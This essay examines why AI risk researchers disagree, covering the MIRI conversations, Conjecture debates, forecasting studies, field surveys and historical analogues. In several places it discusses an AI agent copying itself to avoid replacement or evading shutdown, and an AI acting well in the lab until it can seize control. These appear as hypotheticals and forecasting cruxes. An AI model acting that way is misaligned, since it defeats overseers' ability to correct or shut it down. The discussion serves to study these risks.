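Shah's summary of the debate for his newsletter is a better test, because he knew the subject well and asked both men to check his draft. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", since he had only been answering Ngo's questions. He also denied finding one of Ngo's hopes "plausible", though Shah had taken the word from Yudkowsky's remark that the hope was among the more plausible miracles. Ngo objected to "narrow AI", because he meant any system below a world-destroying level of intelligence and agency, including quite general ones. If an expert needed this many corrections, ordinary forum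 readers probably misunderstand a good deal.

But Shah could still say why he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought that several imperfect methods might keep AI safe until it was capable enough to help end the danger, that an AI might acquire good enough goals without much special effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest actions. He wished the debate had spent more time on whether a limited AI could do better alignment research than people, which he considered a major crux.

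Yudkowsky blamed optimism on abstract descriptions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). People may imagine "an AGI that just helps humans" handing over complete instructions for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. If he is right, some hopeful arguments use the same phrase for two different systems, and describing one system in detail would expose the change.

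After the series ended, participants and readers discussed a related word, "mainline", in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). One of them felt that Yudkowsky spoke from his mainline while others said things that were merely not absurd. Shah took a mainline to be a single confident story about the future, and thought that reasoning from one was so obviously bad that he must have misunderstood. Another participant said that working through one detailed example, even an unlikely one, helps check that a set of expectations is consistent. For instance, someone who claims to imagine a number that is both even and odd can't defend the claim by giving 14 as an even number and 7 as an odd one. Shah agreed that the technique was very useful and said he often used it, but he wouldn't have called it a mainline.

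The participants had found a useful technique they agreed on, but they still disagreed about which futures were likely. One participant suggested why this was hard to settle. Everyone accepts that any fully detailed future is improbable, but Yudkowsky may reject a hopeful one because it breaks a regularity he believes in, while the person he is debating considers it unlikely only in its details.

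By the end of his session with Yudkowsky, Ngo felt he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. Soares thought their main difference was about whether there would be a long period when AI systems could transform the economy but weren't yet dangerous. Ngo hoped people would learn to align AI during that period, while Yudkowsky mostly didn't expect such a period. They could state this disagreement about future events without using the word "consequentialist".

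Sometimes Yudkowsky had a reason not to explain himself fully, a problem that better vocabulary can't solve. In a later session, Soares, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed an argument that would have required a theory of how to make AI more capable. Yudkowsky thought that publishing such a theory would do harm if it was true, and that an argument based on it would be unsound if it was false.

### Double crux and the Conjecture discussions

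In these conversations Soares kept asking for cruxes, which are the main idea of double crux. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI, taught the technique at its workshops. Suppose Mara wants to cut off the server agent's access to other machines, and Joel wants to keep it.

1. Each looks for a belief that would reverse their opinion if it turned out to be wrong. Mara would leave the access alone if she learned that the agent wouldn't copy itself to avoid replacement. Joel would cut it off if he learned that it would.
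2. They now have a double crux, since they disagree about the copying and it would change both their minds.
3. They stop arguing about access and ask whether the agent would copy itself, perhaps by testing it on an isolated network.

If Mara would still want to cut off the access because she also worries about hackers, the copying isn't her crux and they have to keep looking. The method works best when an opinion depends on one or two beliefs. Someone with a dozen weak reasons may have no crux.

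Conjecture, an AI safety company, arranged discussions on this model at the end of 2022. According to its retrospective, each pair wrote to each other on a private channel for about two hours, and a moderator, when available, looked for cruxes. Participants could edit the transcript or veto its publication. Even so, many people who wanted to take part said their organisations wouldn't approve. An OpenAI researcher took part, but the discussion stayed private after OpenAI strongly recommended against publishing it. The public record of such debates therefore leaves out some researchers whose employers objected.

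Conjecture was able to publish some of the discussions, including one between Christiano and Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought AI developers were in a "race to the bottom", alignment was hard in ways people handle badly, and there wasn't much time. Christiano expected alignment to receive 5 to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5%. But Christiano suspected that Alfour wouldn't count much of the spending as real alignment work, and Alfour agreed, so the two forecasts were partly about different things. Alfour's main worry was that money would rarely turn into useful research.

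They also sorted out a technical confusion. In Christiano's simplified plan, developers train a planning AI by judging a sample of its decisions with the help of a supervisor AI. Alfour asked how the supervisor could keep up if the planner learned from its surroundings, for instance by using a calculator. Christiano explained that the two would be parts of the same model and would see the same data, including the calculator's results.

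Alfour's remaining worry was that an AI could take notes, use tools and become part of a larger system that pursued something nobody intended. Christiano agreed that even one AI with "pencil and paper" could in principle end up deliberately disempowering everyone without representing this internally. He also broadly agreed that methods such as human feedback and interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, wouldn't address this risk. But he thought the argument only raised another question, which was why nobody had caught the danger when evaluating the AI's plans.

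Their last disagreement was about warning signs. Christiano expected some, such as failed attempts by AI systems to seize control, and thought they would persuade the leading companies to slow down, though probably for no more than a year or two. Alfour expected companies not to be persuaded by bad behaviour in laboratory tests, and thought an AI outside the laboratory would behave well until it was strong enough to win. The two-hour discussion clarified their differences, but the published summary records no change in either man's overall outlook.

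In 2023 Soares argued that trying to resolve long-standing disagreements had little value. The transcripts support him if the aim is to change an opponent's mind. Conjecture, which had other aims, argued that public statements hold people to consistent positions, that commenters point out mistakes, and that debates can give later arguments a better starting point. Shah's revised summary is a small example of this. But readers may get less from a raw transcript. One reader asked for a short version of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, received several paragraphs, and asked for something shorter.

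### The forecasting tournament and its follow-up

These conversations seldom required participants to give a numerical estimate at the start and again at the end. The Forecasting Research Institute did require this in a tournament about risks to humanity, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the case for AI risk before and needed more time to absorb it.

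The institute tested this explanation with an adversarial collaboration, a method that consciousness researchers have also used. Opponents work together under a neutral moderator, show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A refereed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), later appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

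The study ran through April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues started recruiting with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

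The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and could question outside experts in three seminars. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with a member of the other group, and the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The forecasters were predicting whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. With a definition this strict, they had little room to disagree about what "catastrophe" meant.

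| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of the political and public response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. Similarly, Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he didn't remember Christiano's arguments about AI progress shifting him at all, but that events such as the success of AlphaZero had shifted him a lot.

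### Whether the two groups understood each other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was technically difficult, progress was fast, and competition would make developers careless. The researchers concluded that failure to understand the debate was unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

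A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. Each group thought the future the other expected depended on a long chain of events. The omission was important because the sceptics could have repeated every other argument accurately without seeing that their opponents started from the opposite default.

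Rosenberg and colleagues also judged how well the lists matched themselves, and didn't directly ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. The result is good evidence against gross misunderstanding, but a person can list an opponent's arguments without understanding why the opponent finds them convincing.

One concerned participant, summarizing the sceptics, wrote that arguments for AI risk use "vague, ambiguous concepts" such as intelligence and that arguments of this type are often wrong. Ngo made a similar complaint. Someone can understand a loosely worded argument and still give it little weight because of the wording.

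### What would have changed their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Their risk estimate if it didn't happen follows from these numbers, because the two possibilities have to average out to the present estimate:

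P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event)

Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28%. If AI doesn't show this, her estimate must fall to about 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

Uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Alice starts with about 0.722 bits of uncertainty about catastrophe, and learning the answer to this question would leave her with 0.707 on average. That reduction of about 2% made it one of the better questions for the concerned group. The table gives each group's median probability for some of the events, and the median share of uncertainty that learning whether each one happened would remove.

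| Event by 2030 | Concerned: probability | Sceptics: probability | Concerned: uncertainty removed | Sceptics: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
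| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The METR question narrowed the gap between the groups the most. For a typical pair with one member from each group, it would be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond to several events at once, so a combination might narrow the gap further. The sceptics' low starting forecasts also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

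A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median estimate from about 24% to 2% and leave the sceptics' at 0.10%. It would therefore reassure people who already take the theory seriously but do almost nothing to bring the groups' reasoning together. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The five named researchers were Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, and the first four had taken part in the 2021 conversations.

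Wording made some cruxes less useful. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but a question about published demonstrations of it had no value as a crux for the median member of either group. One participant called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so much on who would judge what counted as a demonstration. People may also have pictured different events when they answered the same question. For example, when asked about an AI that "resists being shut down", a worried person may imagine it defying governments, while a sceptic may imagine a technicality. Some of the disagreement that remained after the cruxes could therefore be verbal.

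### Agreement about the long run

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

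The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

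Rosenberg and colleagues call these differences of worldview. A commenter on the institute's summary replied that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look more like attachment to a conclusion than a worldview. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. The study covered only one subject, so it can't separate these explanations.

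Most participants were not theoretical alignment researchers, and none of the exercises asked them to assess a theorem or a definition. The study is therefore mainly evidence about why the field fails to convince capable outsiders. The 2021 conversations are better evidence about disputes within the field, but they involved only a few people and measured nothing systematically. In both cases, people cleared up misunderstandings and still disagreed about what would happen, so misunderstanding can't be the whole cause.

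### How the forecasts have fared

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given the benchmark results that occurred a probability of only 9.7%.

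The participants in the 2023 study also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. But by the participants' own 2023 estimates, this should have changed their risk estimates only slightly. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was slightly lower if AI solved them.

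Fast progress weakens the sceptics' argument that AI dangerous enough to cause extinction won't arrive before 2100. It doesn't weaken their argument that killing everyone is hard, or show what goals advanced systems will have. The concerned group may also have expected too much of governments. They gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before release by 2030, while the sceptics gave 10%. That question is still open, but the White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) notes in "What's In A Name?".

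The METR question is also open, because the Hugging Face incident falls short of showing that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. A positive answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate about tenfold, to 1%, still far below the concerned group's estimate.

Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement about a middle period has also been partly tested. AI systems now solve open mathematical problems and write most of the leading laboratories' code, and no catastrophe has followed. This looks more like the future Ngo hoped for, but Yudkowsky hadn't ruled it out. In 2021 he said he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years of systems that could dramatically increase world output and were actually used to do so.

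## What surveys, citation counts and fieldwork show

The arranged debates involved a few dozen people who had agreed to spend hours on the subject. Surveys and counts of published papers can cover hundreds or thousands of researchers, but they can measure only simpler things, such as whether someone knows a term or has written a paper with a person from another camp.

### Who knows the terms

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning.

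| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
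| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling which variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data | 43% |

Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who "had heard of" the term, but that share was higher, because some of the other 79% had heard of it or knew a little about it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialized terms from their own field, so ordinary specialization explains some of the unfamiliarity.

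The respondents who worried least about AI tended to know the fewest safety terms. Of those less familiar with scalable oversight, 41% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well or fairly well. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it and learn its terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship and were presumably concerned before they applied. There were at most about ten of them, but only about 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so this small group could account for much of the pattern. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated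 is also weak, at −0.23, and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to blame their concern on ignorance.

People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Just over half the respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

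Field included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated nine statements before and after. Three passages warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also didn't test vocabulary. A researcher could test that by giving half of a group of sceptics the standard arguments with the technical terms explained, and the other half the same arguments in plain words.

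The 2023 study of AI risk forecasts is better evidence about familiarity, because its sceptics studied the subject at length and hardly changed their estimates. In Field's survey, some objections to the passages were also about evidence. One respondent complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and someone who knew every term in the table could make the same complaint.

Field divides opinion into two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent", but the answers overlap more than this suggests. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, although Field assigns them to opposite worldviews. The statements are compatible, since a risk can be real and still be exaggerated.

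### What "disengaged" means in a count of 3,555 papers

AI ethics researchers might also be expected to know the safety literature. They mostly study harms from present systems, such as discrimination and automated decisions that people can't appeal. Their concerns are close to the ideal of social judiciousness, while many safety researchers care more about takeover avoidance. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how much researchers in each field discuss the other, using 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

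A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it combines the two fields' ideas. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four combinations of high and low scores.

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
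|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text wasn't available. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A safety paper about helping an image classifier cope with blurred photographs would score 1 on both scales because it didn't mention ethics. 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. A paper that cites the other field in passing scores 2 for engagement and still counts as disengaged if its integration score is low.

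The 95.4% figure therefore shows that few papers discuss the relationship between safety and ethics at any length. Most papers in any field are about a narrow problem, so without a similar count for another pair of neighbouring fields, it is unclear whether this is unusual.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves, including 100 that the model had classified as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. At first it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from its scores, and changed their own when the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model. Scoring errors matter most for the three small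 categories, where moving a dozen papers would noticeably change the results, but they are unlikely to change the finding that most papers are disengaged.

The papers' topics help explain the lack of discussion between the fields. About a fifth of the disengaged papers were about robustness, such as keeping a system reliable when someone attacks it, but none of the 91 papers in the confrontation and bridging categories were. Researchers discuss the other field more when they write about how machines should learn human values. About a quarter of the bridging papers and more than a third of the confrontational ones dealt with methods for this, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. In some of the confrontational papers, researchers doubt that people's conflicting values can be combined into one target for a machine. Großmann raised a similar objection to the idea of alignment, and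 that objection would still apply if the vocabulary changed.

A second language model recorded whether papers outside the disengaged group accepted particular risks and remedies. It classed 71% as endorsed, 26% as accepted with conditions and 1.4% as contested. These figures may overstate agreement, because the model drew its list of risks and remedies from the same papers, and papers tend to endorse what they were written to promote. Nobody compared the model's judgements with a human reader's.

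The safety papers are also very different from the work of theoretical alignment researchers. Many come from the same researchers' earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which covered 383 papers that they found mainly by searching databases for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". The largest group of these dealt with noise and outliers in data. In the 2026 study, agent foundations is only part of one of 70 kinds of safety method. Neither collection includes posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

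The boundary between the two fields is also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most of AI ethics. On that definition, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured a gap between two specialities of one field. The gap would be just as wide, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

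### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the same divide through co-authorship. They chose this over citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, while writing a paper together shows that people have worked on the same problem. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

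Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. They labelled papers by keyword and authors by their papers, so two people who have published only with each other will always get the same label. Some of the 83.1% therefore comes from the method. Because the labels depend on the words people use, the result also can't provide independent evidence on whether vocabulary keeps the fields apart.

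The labels also make the divide look sharper than it is. Just over half of the 4,564 authors were "mixed" because their papers contained keywords from both lists. A single paper could put someone in this group, and the safety list included general terms such as "autonomous systems". The overall figure depends a good deal on how mixed authors are counted.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the fields. They traced the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers in which each person had written a paper with the next. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would break down without them. But when they kept the network the same and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration arises because a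 few people write many papers with many others, which would be true however one divided the network.

Another comparison with random labels gives better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. So the fields are further apart than they would be by chance, though the gap is smaller than the 83.1% figure suggests.

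Roytburg and Miller accept that people can read and learn from researchers they never write with, and say they measured social and institutional separation.

### Forum posts, papers and outside checks

*Researching Alignment Research*, a 2022 comparison of the Alignment Forum with arXiv, is still the main source on the forums, where theorists do much of their work. Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort the posts and papers into five clusters: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They used other LessWrong posts only as a baseline, so the count leaves out some of the field's informal writing. An error in how they collected the arXiv papers also makes the number of papers appear to fall.

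Kirchner and colleagues thought that the field's preference for sharing ideas quickly had made it opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. This is plausible, but a count of posts and papers doesn't measure how hard newcomers find it to enter the field.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since, so it is best read as a record of the field before language models changed it. The 2025 *Shallow review* covers more recent work, but according to its *Methodology* page, it is organised by research agenda and can list the same work under several, so it can show which topics are active but not how much of the writing is on forums.

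Moving work from forums into papers would not guarantee that anyone checks it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or similar test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie concludes that independent checks can't be common, but ten papers are too few to establish that. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. Navaie also classified the papers alone, and all ten were about experimental subjects such as training from human feedback. If outside checks are rare in experimental work too, their absence from theoretical work may have less to do with forums than critics suppose.

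### A community with its own forums and prizes

Counts of papers don't show how people enter a field and learn what it values. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) studied this in four parts of the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

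Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and reads the forums' research papers in the evenings. Eventually the student notices that the same community has shaped their career and is starting to influence companies, journalists and governments. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations in 2022. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt later that year, but the community carried on.

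This account suggests how beliefs and research could reinforce each other. If people use the same forums to choose careers, publish their work and judge one another's arguments, someone who doubts the shared assumptions may leave early or never join. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately didn't study other communities in depth, so their work can't show whether this one is unusually closed. Many academic fields also have their own conferences, prizes and career advice.

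The paper appeared in a 2024 issue of the journal First Monday called *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, so readers had reason to expect criticism. The community said little about it in public. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader found them hard to read and couldn't find the main point. The poster explained that they weren't the author, and a third comment was about formatting. Nobody in the thread discussed whether the paper's description was accurate.

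The description also fits poorly with the idea that theorists disagree because they don't share a language. People who read the same books and argue on the same forums should understand one another better than strangers do. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Ngo all belong to this community, but they disagree about whether people will be able to control advanced AI. The shared culture may confuse outsiders more than it divides members.

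### Separation as a cause or an effect

Roytburg and Miller write that the barriers between safety and ethics are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". Their network can't show this, because it records who worked together, not why. They also describe two disagreements that could explain the separation. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about human extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. From an engineering point of view, calls for justice or inclusion can be too general to build into a system. People who disagree about priorities have little reason to write papers together, even if they understand each other.

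Separation may also do some good. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more joint work on shared problems but note that merging communities could dilute independent lines of research. Two groups with different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. Separation would therefore harm theoretical alignment research only where outsiders already had something the theorists needed.

The coherence theorems are one such case. Aumann questioned the completeness axiom in 1962, Omohundro overlooked it in 2007, and Thornley corrected the mistake in 2023. Researchers could measure lost time more directly by collecting the papers and posts that relied on the mistaken claim, checking which of them cited economists or philosophers who had studied incomplete preferences, and seeing whether those were less likely to repeat it. Even then, any difference might arise because people who read widely are more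 careful. It is also hard to judge whether sixteen years is unusually long without knowing how long similar mistakes last in fields with standard definitions and expert referees.

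## Disputes in other fields that shared definitions helped to settle

Thornley corrected Omohundro's oversight about completeness after sixteen years. Biologists in the early twentieth century took about as long to resolve a dispute over heredity, although a statistician had published part of the answer near the start. In complexity theory, people arguing on blogs needed only about a week to show that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP failed.

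### Heredity: smooth variation from separate factors

Francis Galton found that the children of tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents but still taller than average. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* works through his estimate that parents whose heights average 9 cm above the population mean will have children who average 6 cm above it. Karl Pearson and W. F. R. Weldon led the biometricians, a school that studied smoothly varying traits such as height.

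Around 1900 William Bateson and others took up the rediscovered work of Gregor Mendel, who had explained inheritance in pea plants by separate factors, now called genes. These factors produced distinct types with nothing in between. Bateson's school and its opponents fought over whether Mendel's factors could explain heredity in general, and whether evolution works through small differences or abrupt ones.

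In his presidential address at a scientific meeting in Cambridge in 1904, Bateson argued that striking differences between organisms couldn't have come from gradual change. Weldon objected on the spot. According to *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*, the chairman gave up trying to calm the audience and announced, "Let them fight it out!"

Pearson's former student Udny Yule had already shown in 1902 that the two theories were compatible in a simple case. Suppose a factor has two versions, A and a, and a single A is enough to produce the dominant trait. When hybrids (Aa) breed with one another, a quarter of their offspring are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, so three in four show the trait. Half of the copies in the population are still A, so if these offspring breed at random, the next generation has the same proportions. According to *The History of the Panmictic Population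 Concept and Its Legacy*, Yule concluded that Mendel's laws led to a special case of Pearson's law of ancestral heredity, a formula for predicting a trait from a person's ancestors. His derivation was correct but did not end the quarrel, and the confrontation in Cambridge came two years later.

Yule's case involved one factor and two visible types. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed what happens when many factors affect the same trait. Suppose ten factors affect height, and everyone has two copies of each. Each of the 20 copies is equally likely to be a "tall" or a "short" version, and each tall version adds 2 cm to a minimum height of 150 cm. The chance of having exactly k tall versions is C(20, k) / 2²⁰, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 copies.

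| Tall versions | Height | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 cm | About 1 in a million |
| 5 | 160 cm | 1.5% |
| 8 | 166 cm | 12.0% |
| 10 | 170 cm | 17.6% |
| 12 | 174 cm | 12.0% |
| 15 | 180 cm | 1.5% |
| 20 | 190 cm | About 1 in a million |

With one factor, there would be three heights, occurring in the ratio 1:2:1. With ten factors, there would be 21 heights, only 2 cm apart, and small differences in diet or health would blur them into a smooth curve. Separate factors can therefore produce the continuous variation that the biometricians had measured.

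Fisher also divided the variance of a trait, the average squared distance from the mean, into a part due to inherited factors and a part due to everything else. In this example the inherited factors contribute 20 × ¼ × 2² = 20. If everything else contributes 10, inherited factors account for two thirds (20/30) of the variance. On average, two thirds of the parents' extra height is then due to factors they can pass on. If people choose partners without regard to height, parents who average 9 cm above the mean will have children who average about 6 cm above it, as Galton found.

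The two schools disagreed about how heredity works, so this wasn't a verbal dispute. But part of their disagreement rested on the mistaken mathematical assumption that separate factors can't produce smooth variation. Fisher corrected this mistake with statistical tools that came largely from the biometricians. Correlation was Galton's idea, and Pearson had supplied the mathematics, as *Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease* notes in a review of the field's history.

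Other things had changed by the time Fisher published his argument in 1918. Weldon, one of the fiercest participants, had died in 1906. By 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan had combined Mendel's theory with evidence that chromosomes carry the factors, so Mendelians could point to something physical inside cells. It is hard to say how quickly biologists would have accepted Fisher's argument in 1904, without that evidence and with Weldon and Bateson still arguing bitterly.

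### Fairness: two meanings of "bias" in a risk score

The dispute about COMPAS moved much faster. COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, and some American courts consult it. In May 2016 *Machine Bias*, a report by the news organisation ProPublica, examined its use in Broward County, Florida. It found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and that it more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk.

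Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) puts that accuracy at about 60%.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these claims fit together. She used four quantities for each group of defendants:

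- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program labels high risk, out of all those who don't reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk.

Northpointe's claim was roughly that the predictive value was the same for both groups. ProPublica's was that the false positive and false negative rates were different. The four quantities obey an identity:

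FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

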